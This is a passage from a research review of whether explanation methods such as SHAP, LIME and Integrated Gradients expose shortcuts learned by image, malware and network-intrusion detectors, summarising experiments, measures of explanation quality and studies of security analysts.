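Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and left the others unaware of them. These are the median answers:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Dependent model, no warning | Dependent model, warning |
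|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among participants who had no warning, each type of explanation lowered the dependent model's median rating from 4 to 3. The explanations may have raised some doubt, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and the researchers did not count it as a rejection. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the model. Oddly, those who had a warning but no explanation rated the dependent model above the sound one, so differences of one point may be partly chance. The participants were judging an unfamiliar model of dog breeds, and specialists examining data they know well might do better.

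### Suspected and unsuspected shortcuts

Whether an explanation helps depends on what the investigator already knows. An investigator who suspects a tag and has tagged images can generate explanations of the model's output for those images and check whether they highlight the tag. But an intervention test, such as the one behind the spurious score, is more direct. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) applies such tests to detectors of faked voices. It lists candidate artefacts in the recordings, alters each in turn and measures the loss of performance. The result is ambiguous if the alteration also hides genuine evidence of a fake.

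A suspected tag is harder to test for with only untagged images, because an attribution can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture and TCAV needs examples of the concept. Often the best option is to make tagged images. Jacobs and colleagues similarly made their own examples, generating Heartbleed attacks that closed their connections.

Unlike someone looking for a known tag, an investigator who suspects nothing has to come across a suitable input by chance, explain the right output for it, and recognise what the explanation shows. If an artefact occurs in 1% of flows, there is about a 60% chance that none of 50 randomly chosen flows will contain it. Even if one does, the artefact has to stand out from everything else the attribution highlights, and the investigator can't tell from the attribution alone whether the model depends on it.

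Unsuspected shortcuts can be found, as the missing Ethernet headers showed. The surrogate tree that led Jacobs and colleagues to them covered the whole detector, so they did not have to choose the right recording to explain. Adebayo and colleagues did not test surrogate trees. Combining many local explanations may also help. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports that earlier researchers found spurious strategies by grouping similar attributions, without knowing in advance what to look for. *Hide and Seek* (2026) used two image datasets to measure how much attribution the real content of an image received. That amount fell as models relied more on a planted shortcut, and it correlated with the models' accuracy on clean images (0.85 and 0.82). An investigator might notice such a drop without knowing what had replaced the real content,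 but would need a sound model for comparison.

### False alarms on sound models

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) studied false alarms in more detail. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs with a translucent watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, on half of each, or on no images. Networks trained with the watermark mostly on dogs learned the shortcut. Their AUROC, the chance that the network ranks a random dog above a random cat, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes of test images. Networks trained with the watermark on half of each class scored about 0.89 on all the test sets.

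The team then applied five attribution methods to the same test images with and without the watermark. When the watermark was present, the marked area received about twice the average attribution, whichever way they had trained the network. The watermark's presence explained 42–72% of the variation in attribution, depending on the method and the networks compared. Whether the network had learned it as a shortcut or as an irrelevant mark explained only 2–3%. The watermark received the most attribution in networks trained without it. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no network, produced similar pictures.

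One of the methods was layer-wise relevance propagation, with the settings that an earlier team had used to find a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. That discovery is a standard example of explanations exposing a shortcut. Clark and colleagues show that the same highlighting can appear when a network has learned no such shortcut, though they don't show that the horse classifier ignored the watermark.

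Some of this attribution may still be faithful. Networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean images but 0.85 on the test set where most dog images and few cat images had a watermark, so the unfamiliar mark affected their outputs. The researchers also ignored the sign of the attributions, which might have helped to distinguish the networks. A network that has learned the shortcut should count the watermark as evidence for "dog", whereas other networks have less reason to favour either class. The researchers tested one type of network with default settings, and only on images.

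A model can also have a good reason to use a feature that has no link with the label. Suppose each active user of a network generates 20 packets per second, and the number of users has nothing to do with attacks. A flood detector that calculates

packets per second − 20 × active users

is better than one that only counts packets. An attribution that credits the number of users is faithful, but an expert might mistake this feature for a shortcut and remove it. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) reports that several popular attribution methods give credit to suppressors. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, developed a correction that reduces this credit. It suits someone looking for features related to the label, but an investigator who wants to know what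 the model uses might then miss one.

To check whether a classifier relies on a suspicious cue that an explanation highlights, *UNMASK* (2026) examines texts that contain the cue but whose correct label contradicts it. If the classifier outputs the label associated with the cue more often on these texts than when the cue is absent, the cue is then tested by intervention. *ICON decomposition* (2026) uses skin images with planted marks, and its tests include sound models, which do not depend on the marks. It found one of the marks encoded in the early layers of both a dependent and a sound network, simply because the mark was in the test images.

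### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, challenged the conclusion that explanations are ineffective for unknown shortcuts. They began with the measures Adebayo and colleagues had used. The cause-for-concern measure barely distinguished simulated attributions that always highlighted the right area, which scored 0.991, from attributions made of random noise, which scored 0.996.

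As an alternative, they trained 100 dependent and 100 sound models for each of three planted artefacts. A separate classifier learned to distinguish the two kinds using explanations from 70 models of each, and was then tested on the remaining 30 of each. Guessing would be right half the time. With Integrated Gradients, the classifier was right 72–83% of the time on one set of simple shapes and 99–100% on another. On the second set, it was at least 98% accurate even for images that had no artefact and came from an unaffected class, where people could see no obvious sign of a problem.

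So the attributions contained more information than a person could see. But the classifier had learned from 70 models that depended on the same artefact, and anyone able to train those models already knows what the artefact is. The experiment used only toy images and does not show that a classifier could recognise a new kind of shortcut.

### Malware and network data

Adebayo and colleagues confirmed that their models depended on the shortcut, compared them with sound models, and included investigators who didn't know about the shortcut. No experiment on malware or network traffic appears to have done all three. The closest tests have known answers, but to narrower questions.

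In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) added exact copies of 20 features to the data for a Windows malware detector. The total SHAP credit of the original features fell from 4.08 to 2.06, and the copies received 2.26, while the detector's accuracy did not change. With another type of tree-based model and up to 100 copies, some groups of features lost more than 80% of their credit and others gained. They describe the detectors as fixed, but they also attribute the pattern to which copies the trees split on. If the detectors did use the copies, crediting them was at least partly correct. Even so, an investigator who looked only at the highest-ranked features could miss a shortcut whose credit was spread over several columns.

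As the earlier example of the attacker's address showed, SHAP's exact definition can credit a feature that the detector ignores. Mohseni and colleagues proved that this credit can even change sign from one dataset to another. If the detector uses only feature B, the credit for an ignored feature R is

½ × (average score of files with this value of R − average score of all files)

Suppose a detector never uses a certain compiler trace. Its average score is 0.5, but files with the trace average 0.3 because most of them are benign. The trace then gets an attribution of −0.1. In a dataset where files with the trace average 0.7, it gets +0.1.

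In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) altered features of network flows and checked how highly LIME ranked them. LIME put the altered feature first in 6.4% of cases and among the top three in 20.0%. These figures rose to 15.2% and 38.4% when they modified LIME so that its copies of a flow obeyed network protocol rules, such as that a flow that does not use TCP can't have TCP flags. The altered features were not shortcuts from training, and the detector may not have relied on all of them, so a low rank is not always a mistake. Still, the results give little reason to expect the top-ranked feature in a network explanation to be the right one.

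### Named features and raw bytes

Named features avoid some difficulties of the image experiments. Every flow has a value in every column, so an investigator does not need to find the rare input that contains a tag. Because the columns are named, the investigator may also recognise a timestamp as an artefact without having suspected it beforehand. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), people without machine-learning expertise were more likely to perceive bias in biased models when the explanations were easier to understand.

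Some shortcuts are not confined to a single feature. In the Heartbleed recordings, the attacker left connections open, which affected several time measurements that each look like reasonable evidence. This shortcut is more like the blurred background than the tag, because it is spread across the input and doesn't look out of place. A detector can also combine acceptable features in an unacceptable way, which a list of separate attributions may not show.

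Shortcuts are likely to be harder to recognise in raw bytes than in images. A person can easily recognise a hospital tag, but not what byte 49 means in the VPN recordings. The encoding may also cause false alarms. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour scale so that dark areas had the high numbers, some attribution methods assigned less importance to watermarked areas instead of more, although the pictures were the same. If a network treats byte values as quantities, high values may similarly receive more importance, but nobody seems to have tested this with planted shortcuts in traffic.

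Bytes are easier to judge when they are translated into named fields. *Bias in the Shadows* presents a tool that parses each packet with a standard program, then ranks the fields by how strongly each is associated with the label, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (a perfect match). A specialist reviews the highest-ranked fields. The tool requires neither a model nor prior suspicion of a particular field, and the researchers applied it to 19 datasets. However, it scores each field separately, so it can miss two fields that are associated with the label only in combination. Parsing also assigns every byte to its correct field, which could hide a misalignment like the one in the VPN recordings, where the network received bytes by position, without field names.

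An attacker can plant a shortcut too. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) describes an attacker who adds a trigger to traffic data, changes the labels and uploads the result to a public site such as Kaggle. An intrusion detector trained on this data could then let through any attack that carries the trigger. The victim would have no reason to suspect that pattern, and clean test data would not contain it.

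## Measurements of explanation quality on security models

Without a planted shortcut, researchers have no known answer to check an explanation against, so they measure other properties, such as whether removing the highlighted features changes the model's output and whether running the explanation method again highlights the same features.

### Six measures

Warnecke and colleagues proposed six measures for explanations in security. The main one, descriptive accuracy, is a removal test. The researcher sets the k highest-ranked features of an input to zero and records the detector's new score for the class it originally chose:

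DA(k) = f(x with its top k features set to zero)

Suppose a model gives an app a score of 0.95 for "malicious", and a researcher removes the five features that the explanation ranks highest. If the score drops to 0.2, those features mattered. If it stays at 0.9, they mattered little or other features carry the same information. The researcher repeats this for more and more features, plots the scores and takes the area under the curve. Although the measure is called descriptive accuracy, a smaller area means a better explanation, because the score falls quickly when the features that matter most are removed first.

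Sparsity measures how few features an explanation singles out, which matters because an analyst can't check thousands of them. Warnecke and colleagues scale the attributions to between −1 and 1, then plot the share that lies within a distance r of zero as r goes from 0 to 1. Sparsity is the area under this curve, and a higher value means the explanation singles out fewer features. For one malicious Android app, layer-wise relevance propagation assigned values above 0.2 to 14 instructions, while LEMNA did so for 2,048.

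The other four measures concern practical use. A method is complete if it produces a usable explanation for every possible input. Stability is the share of top features that stay the same across repeated runs on the same input, and efficiency is computing time. Robustness is resistance to tampering, since people can manipulate explanations to misrepresent a model. Warnecke and colleagues judged robustness from earlier research, without an experiment.

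### A comparison of six methods

In 2019, the team applied these measures to the four networks they had rebuilt: Drebin+, Mimicus+, DAMD and VulDeePecker. The networks have only four to six layers, so the exact figures are now mainly of historical interest. These are averages over the four:

| Method | Removal score (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Stability | Seconds per explanation |
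|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |
| Simple gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 |

Integrated Gradients had the best average removal score, where lower is better, and SHAP had the worst. The gap between methods depended heavily on the network. On DAMD, which takes an Android app's instructions as input, Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation scored about 0.5, while all the other methods scored at least 0.858. On VulDeePecker, LIME and Integrated Gradients scored about the same (0.571 and 0.574). Warnecke and colleagues recommended Integrated Gradients or relevance propagation for anyone with access to a network's parameters, and LIME for everyone else.

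With LIME, LEMNA and SHAP, repeated runs of the same method shared fewer than half of their top features on every network. On DAMD, where an app can have more than 500,000 features, the overlap was 4% or less. One likely reason is that LIME and LEMNA used only 500 altered copies per explanation, a tenth of the number in Ribeiro and colleagues' timing test. More copies would make the results more stable but slower to compute.

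The same three methods often failed on benign files. They need the detector to label some altered copies of a file malicious and others benign, and Warnecke and colleagues found that having 5% of the copies in the smaller group can be enough. Only 31% of the benign apps in the Drebin+ data reached that level, because deleting features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. For one benign app, SHAP gave every feature a value of zero. An investigator who used these methods could therefore miss a shortcut that marks files as benign, such as the address play.google.com in Arp and colleagues' Android experiment.

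An outside auditor usually lacks the access that Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation need. Warnecke and colleagues therefore trained substitute networks on a detector's outputs and explained the substitutes. These explanations shared about 70% of their top ten features with the original's for Drebin+ and about 55% for Mimicus+. They considered this better than using a black-box method, although at least three of the ten features typically differed.

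### Stability and agreement between methods

A deterministic method repeats the same calculation every time, so it gets a perfect stability score whether or not the calculation reflects the detector. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, give the example of software that highlights the edges in a picture, which would produce the same result in every run, and similar results for similar pictures, without using the classifier. Simple gradients were perfectly stable in the 2019 comparison, yet removing the instructions they ranked highest had little effect on DAMD's output.

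Fan and colleagues compared five black-box methods on Android malware detectors: LIME, SHAP, LEMNA and two that produce rules, Anchor and LORE. A rule lists conditions that together are enough for the label, for example that an app reads the phone's subscriber number and doesn't load web pages. The detectors were random forests with 295 features, which the team trained on five malware collections and on benign apps from Google's store. For each app, the team compared the methods' lists of top features in pairs:

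similarity = 2 × features in common / total length of the two lists

The average similarity was below 0.3 on every dataset. For one app, LIME and LEMNA scored the permission to read text messages as evidence of malware (+0.011 and +0.255), while SHAP scored it as evidence against malware (−0.085). The rules from Anchor and LORE had no feature in common.

Some of this disagreement arises because the explanations differ in length. The rules for malware detection contained only about three to five features on average. Even if a list of LIME's top 20 features included all the features of a three-feature rule, the similarity would be only 0.26. However, length does not explain why the text-message permission received opposite signs. An analyst who saw only one of those explanations would not know that another method had reversed the sign.

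The team also tested stability by training four almost identical forests, with 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees, and comparing the explanations of the same app across the four. LIME was the most stable method on four of the five malware detection datasets. When the task was to name the malware family, LIME and SHAP both scored about 0.85, while LEMNA averaged less than 0.4. For one app, LORE's rule for the 99-tree forest required that the app not send text messages, but its rule for the 100-tree forest required that it did, so one of the rules does not describe the app.

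Faithful explanations should differ between two forests that use different features, so a change between models is not always an error. In one dataset, though, the three most informative features were the same in all four forests, which suggests that the models were similar and that much of the variation came from the explanation methods.

### Impossible inputs

Most explanation methods run the detector on altered inputs, some of which could never occur. For example, a UDP flow can't contain the TCP flags that open and close connections, and a flow's average packet size can't exceed its maximum. The detector still scores such inputs, but nothing in its training constrained those scores.

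El-Mahmoud and colleagues proved that these meaningless scores can determine an explanation. In an invented example, one detector gives every UDP flow a score of 0.2, and another gives 0.2 plus 0.5 for each TCP flag. They agree on every real UDP flow, because no UDP flow has a TCP flag. But a method that adds flags to its altered copies of a flow will get different scores from the two detectors, and will credit the flags only in the second. An investigator might conclude that the second detector judges UDP traffic by its TCP flags, which could never happen in practice.

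The theorem applies to any method that queries a detector a finite number of times. If the method queries only valid inputs, two detectors that give the same reply to every valid input receive the same explanation. El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove this by following the queries in order. The first query is the same for both detectors, so the replies match and the method makes the same second query, and this continues to the last query. Conversely, if the reply to one invalid query can change the explanation, agreement on all valid inputs does not determine the explanation.

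A reply here includes everything the method uses, so for gradient methods it includes derivatives as well as scores. At a real UDP flow, the derivative with respect to the number of TCP flags is 0 for the first invented detector and 0.5 for the second. Simple gradients would therefore explain the two detectors differently without running either on an impossible flow.

For methods that use random copies, the theorem limits the probability that two such detectors receive different explanations. It is no higher than the probability that a run includes an invalid query, calculated for whichever detector is less likely to receive one. A run that draws thousands of unrestricted copies will probably include at least one impossible flow, so the limit is useful mainly for methods designed to avoid such flows.

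The theorem guarantees consistency but not correctness, so a method that always named the same ten features would satisfy it. Valid inputs can also be unrealistic. In the earlier example, the attacking machine was active only at certain hours. A flow from it at another time breaks no protocol rule, but the training data contains no such flow. El-Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish three levels: inputs that obey the rules, inputs that resemble real data, and inputs that someone could produce with actual packets. Their experiments enforced only the first.

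### Results with protocol rules

El-Mahmoud and colleagues' standard version of LIME draws random values for the copies instead of blanking features. Their protocol-aware version chooses a protocol, takes values such as flags from training flows with that protocol, and adds random noise to quantities such as packet sizes. It then repairs each copy, for instance by deleting TCP flags from flows that don't use TCP and recalculating totals that no longer add up. Both versions finish the same way, by fitting a linear model to the detector's scores.

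The team compared the two on three kinds of detector and four public datasets. They measured repeatability as the number of top features common to repeated runs, divided by the number of different features across the runs. Each cell gives the standard result first and the protocol-aware result second:

| Dataset | Neural network | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 0.17, 0.52 | 0.23, 0.74 | 0.15, 0.62 |
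| CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.37, 0.45 | 0.52, 0.67 | 0.44, 0.50 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 1.00, 0.48 | 1.00, 0.69 | 1.00, 0.43 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 1.00, 0.39 | 1.00, 0.86 | 1.00, 0.60 |

In the six settings where standard LIME was perfectly repeatable, the protocol-aware version averaged 0.575, so two lists of equal length shared roughly 73% of their features. The protocol-aware version's average was almost the same in the other six settings, at 0.58, while standard LIME averaged 0.31. The perfect scores therefore seem to result from how standard LIME chose its copies on those two datasets. A fixed random seed would also produce a score of exactly 1, and El-Mahmoud and colleagues do not report the seeds they used.

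To measure faithfulness, the team replaced top-ranked features with their average values and calculated the correlation between the size of each feature's attribution and the resulting fall in the detector's score. A correlation of 1 is ideal, and a negative one means that features with larger attributions tended to matter less. Switching from standard LIME to the protocol-aware version changed the correlation's sign in five of the 12 comparisons, including all four with the neural network. The average across the four datasets fell from 0.28 to −0.07 for the neural network but rose from 0.38 to 0.49 for random forests.

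The results do not establish that the protocol rules made LIME worse for neural networks, because the faithfulness test can itself create impossible inputs. Inserting an average value into one field may contradict the others, which is why El-Mahmoud and colleagues extend their theorem to such tests. They also changed the sampling and the repair step together and did not count the impossible inputs, so it is unclear which change caused the difference. The protocol-aware version took about 1.7 seconds per explanation, compared with about 0.1 for the standard one.

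Their ranking contradicts the 2019 comparison, in which SHAP came last. For the neural network, standard SHAP had the highest average correlation (0.63), followed by Integrated Gradients (0.57), DeepLIFT (a relative of relevance propagation, 0.51) and LIME (0.28). SHAP was also perfectly repeatable this time because the team used deterministic versions of it. The two studies differ in their data, detectors and definition of faithfulness, so there is no general answer to which method is best.

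Agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence that their explanations are accurate. Protocol-aware versions of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients ranked features almost identically, with a correlation of 0.971 on one dataset. However, both methods explained the same network and compared each flow with the same reference flow, so a poor choice of reference would have affected both. Over all pairs of detectors and methods, the average rank correlation was between 0.26 and 0.31, partly because the comparisons included different detectors.

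In another test, El-Mahmoud and colleagues kept only the features with the highest attributions and trained new detectors on them. With the ranking from protocol-aware Integrated Gradients, they dropped 90.5% of the input while the typical F1 score fell by less than one percentage point. This shows that the top-ranked features are predictive. Shortcuts are also predictive, so a list made up entirely of shortcuts could pass the same test.

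### A detector with built-in explanations

Some developers try to avoid these problems by building a detector that produces its own explanations. XSEC, which Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026) present in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, learns ten prototypes for each class. A prototype is a typical pattern, stored as a list of numbers, and each one has a mask that selects a small group of features. XSEC classifies an input in four steps:

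1. Apply each mask, which sets the features outside its group to zero.
2. Use a neural network to turn the selected features into a list of numbers.
3. Calculate how similar this list is to the mask's prototype.
4. Calculate the class probabilities from the similarity scores alone.

For the explanation, XSEC takes the most similar prototypes of the chosen class (using three worked best) and adds up their masks m, weighted by the similarity scores s:

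w = Σ sᵢ × mᵢ

Suppose one mask selects packet size and duration and has a similarity of 2, and another selects duration and port number and has a similarity of 1. Duration then gets an importance of 3, packet size gets 2, and port number gets 1.

This ties the explanation to the classification more closely than LIME does, but the explanation is still incomplete. Prototypes outside the top three also affect the output, and every feature in a mask gets equal credit even if the network in step 2 does not use it.

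XSEC averaged 97.33% accuracy on five datasets of malware, phishing sites and network attacks, compared with about 98.5% for the best other network on each dataset. In phishing detection, XSEC raised false alarms on 7.1% of legitimate pages, while the most accurate alternative did so on 3.1%, a considerable increase in false alarms for a small gain in readability.

Shreekumar and colleagues tested faithfulness in three ways. They kept the top features and randomised the rest, copied the top features into an input from another class, and randomised only the top features. XSEC did best on three of the five datasets in the first test and on one in the second. In the third, the best method was Occlusion, which alters parts of the input and records how the output changes.

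XSEC and every other deterministic method in the comparison had a perfect stability of 1.0. This score is weak evidence of a good explanation. When XSEC was trained without the term that keeps the masks different from one another, the masks for the phishing data became all zeros. Every feature then had an importance of zero for every page, but stability was still 1.0.

Their stability figures for other methods also differ from those of Warnecke and colleagues. Both teams used 135 features from about 10,000 PDF files and compared top-ten feature lists between runs. LIME scored 0.446 in the older study and 0.116 in the newer one, while LEMNA went from 0.304 to 0.381, which reversed the order of the two methods. Different networks and settings may explain the differences, so a single stability figure for a method is of little use.

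A case study of network traffic shows that a stable explanation can point to doubtful evidence. The time to live, the packet field at the top of nPrintML's surrogate tree, was 31 for most benign flows and usually higher for malicious ones. XSEC ranked it among the top three features for both flows that Shreekumar and colleagues examined. LIME, explaining a different network, ranked it 10th and 31st, and SHAP ranked it 8th and 10th. The team counts XSEC's higher rankings in its favour but acknowledges that the time-to-live pattern is specific to the dataset.

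Jacobs and colleagues had traced a similar pattern in CIC-IDS-2017 to the layout of the test network. If the cause is the same here, XSEC's explanation has exposed a shortcut, and its 99.15% accuracy on this dataset is weak evidence of how it would perform on real networks. One of its errors fits this interpretation. It labelled a benign flow malicious when the time to live was 254, the value in the team's malicious example. A simple check would be to change only that value and run XSEC again.

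### Why faithfulness measures disagree

When two measures of faithfulness rank explanations differently, it is tempting to assume that one of them is faulty. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that both can be working correctly. Their example is a model with four features, each present or absent. Its score is 20 when all four are present. Removing only feature 1 lowers the score by 12, and removing only feature 2, 3 or 4 lowers it by 3, 2 or 1. They compare three attributions of the same output:

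| Attributions for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Error in predicting the effect of each removal (lower is better) | Score lost when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Score lost when the top two are absent (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each measure. The first attribution perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but features 1 and 2 have almost no effect without the other two. The example contains no noise or approximation, so better measurement would not resolve the disagreement.

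Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement because an explanation's list of numbers can be read in several ways. One reader may take it as a prediction of what happens when a feature changes, another as a list of features the model needs, and a third as a list of features that are enough on their own. An evaluator has to choose between these readings, decide which altered inputs to compare, and decide how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published measures in these terms and found that such choices account for the differences between them.

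Differences in what the studies tested help to explain their conflicting results on security models. Warnecke and colleagues tested whether the detector relied on the features that the explanation ranked highest. El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether larger attributions corresponded to larger effects. Shreekumar and colleagues tested separately whether the top features were sufficient and whether they were necessary, and different explanation methods did best on the two tests.

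Shanklin and colleagues conclude that evaluators should justify a measure by what people will use the explanation for. They apply this to the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants. Suppose a short credit history and heavy borrowing together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A Shapley calculation assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy borrowing would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the factors named in the notice.

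Someone checking a detector for shortcuts faces a similar choice. The detector in the earlier example responds to either the attacker's address or the hours of the attacks, so the address is enough to trigger an alarm but is not necessary. The address would therefore appear decisive in a test that keeps only the address, and irrelevant in a test that removes only the address. An investigator can use the first test to find out whether the detector would flag an innocent machine that inherits the address, and the second to find out whether deleting the address would fix the detector.

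## Surveys of the literature and studies of security analysts

Most research on explanations in security is meant to help analysts decide what to do about an alert, and much less of it helps developers check a model. Few researchers have tested their explanations on analysts. Those who have usually measured trust, speed or overall accuracy, all of which can improve while people become worse at noticing a model's mistakes.

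### What researchers build explanations for

Nadeem and colleagues include three groups in their classification: a model's designers, its users (such as analysts), and adversaries, who use explanations to attack the model. In one study, Integrated Gradients revealed a few header bytes that malware authors could change to escape detection.

Nadeem and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers, most of them published since 2014, and classified 75. Of these, 58% offered help to users and 22.3% to designers. The 22.3% includes work that only tests explanation methods, so the share that checks detectors for shortcuts is smaller. The team chose representative papers from each problem area instead of a random sample, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the field's priorities.

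Only 14% of the papers included a user study, and the median study had eight participants. Many of the others measured fidelity or computing time, or discussed a few examples, a method that lets researchers show only the explanations that worked. Seventeen papers did not specify who the explanations were for. Another six, including the one that introduced LEMNA, treated the designer and the user as the same person, although the two often work in different departments or organisations.

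Some of the papers also assumed, without checking, that their explanations were faithful. For safety-critical systems, Nadeem and colleagues recommend proving that a surrogate is equivalent to the model. High fidelity on test data is a much weaker requirement, and the misleading surrogate tree for the VPN detector met it.

These counts are not evidence of whether any detector is reliable. A paper counts as model verification whether or not its explanations were correct, and participants in a user study can like an explanation of a badly flawed model.

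A newer survey of tools that screen security alerts, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), also focuses on users. It reports that the value of explanations depends less on separate displays than on how well they fit analysts' existing work. The main obstacles are poor integration with other tools, formats that don't match the concepts analysts use, and delays during live investigations. Removing these obstacles would make explanations easier to use but not more faithful to the model.

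### What a designer needs to know

Nadeem and colleagues trained a detector on CTU-13 to show designers how to check a model. The dataset mixes ordinary traffic with traffic from computers infected by botnet malware, which lets an attacker control many machines at once. They applied SHAP and LIME to 140 flows and also trained a small decision tree on the same data. SHAP and the tree both identified a flow's start time and source port as important. Operating systems usually assign source ports arbitrarily, but the infected machines in CTU-13 used only a small range.

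The team then ran an intervention test on one benign flow that the detector had labelled malicious with 65% probability. When they moved its start time back four weeks, the detector labelled it benign with 94% probability.

In another case, the detector missed a malicious flow to port 3389, which Windows uses for remote desktop connections. Attackers often target this service, yet SHAP listed the port as strong evidence that the flow was benign, because most remote desktop traffic in the CTU-13 training data came from uninfected machines. An analyst who saw only the explanation could not have known this.

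The designer also needs to understand the explanation method. SHAP and LIME had a disagreement rate of 25.5% on the three most important features. For almost all the flows, LIME gave every feature a very low weight. Nadeem and colleagues interpret this as low confidence in the local explanation, though someone could take it to mean that none of the features mattered.

### What practitioners say they want

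Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 security practitioners for about an hour each. Seven were managers, and the rest were researchers, engineers, developers, analysts and a penetration tester, who attacks systems with permission to find their weaknesses. The interviewers described four types of explanation and asked how each might help:

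| Type of explanation | Had encountered it | Thought it would help | Would use it to check the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important features | 3 | 15 | 7 |
| Model's confidence | 7 | 14 | 6 |
| Similar examples | 3 | 16 | 3 |
| Relevant history of the file or machine | 4 | 16 | 2 |

Most participants liked every type of explanation, but few had used them, so their answers are largely predictions. Ten people said they would use explanations to check whether a model was correct, and nine to understand a security event. When checking a model, developers wanted to know whether it had learned the intended features, while analysts wanted to decide whether to follow up a particular alert.

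Some participants worried about having too much information or being misled. One engineer described an analyst who reads a wrong explanation, dismisses the alert as a false alarm and misses a real attack. A researcher said that showing customers the evidence makes results "more convincing", though it could have that effect whether or not the evidence is sound.

Mink and colleagues do not generalise from their 18 interviews, and did not recruit from mainland China or the European Economic Area. Interviews are good for discovering needs that developers have overlooked, such as advice on which machines to disconnect, but they can't show whether the participants would recognise a shortcut in an explanation.

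Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 people who work in security operations and interviewed 24. Participants said they would accept less accurate outputs from a model if the explanations seemed relevant and were backed by evidence. This preference for plausible explanations could lead an organisation to choose the less accurate of two detectors.

In the interviews, analysts asked for short summaries and next steps. They rarely mentioned using detailed charts of feature contributions during live work, although these are the most useful explanations for finding shortcuts a model has learned. Rastogi and colleagues also coded the interviews for how much trust people expressed at different levels of detail, and found that trust was typically highest at a moderate level. This finding describes people's attitudes and doesn't show whether the model they had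 in mind was accurate.

Explanations also take effort to read. Singh and Mulgund (2025), in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification*, found that explanations shifted analysts' attention from the alert to the explanation, which still required mental work.

### Explanations that analysts rarely opened

*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) examines what analysts did when explanations became available in their daily work. Eleven analysts at a large company were already using a detector that labels files such as PDFs as malicious, benign or uncertain. The researchers added a chart of the features with the largest SHAP values and recorded when anyone opened it. They collected data for 36 days before adding the chart and 43 days after.

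The detector raised 2,834 alerts in that time, and analysts promoted 17 of them for further investigation. They opened an older explanation tool for two of the nine alerts promoted before the change, and the new one for two of the eight promoted afterwards. The chart was in a different program from the one where analysts recorded their decisions, and some had missed the training session. Only one analyst completed the researchers' questionnaire about trust.

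Nyre-Yu and colleagues concluded that the tool did not improve the accuracy of decisions. Their published data can't really test this, because it records whether analysts agreed with the detector, not whether either was right. Analysts agreed with the detector in 15 of the 16 promoted cases where it gave a definite label. They opened only four explanations in total, so the study provides little evidence about how explanations affect people who read them. It does show that an organisation can't count on analysts to check a model just because explanations are available.

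The three people who maintained the company's models were more interested. Their work includes finding wrong outputs, deciding the correct labels and choosing which files to add to the training data. All three wanted to see the model's confidence, which the chart left out. The chart also showed only ten features, and these may account for a small part of the total score.

### Speed, accuracy and reported trust

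Experiments can measure decisions directly. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) asked 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students to classify 16 simulated alerts each, with an AI recommendation for every alert. Each participant used four styles of explanation: a confidence bar, a written reason of two or three sentences, a counterfactual, and a hybrid that showed a confidence bar with an optional written reason. The counterfactual described what would have changed the recommendation, such as the source address not being on a list of known threats.

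| Measure | Confidence | Written reason | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
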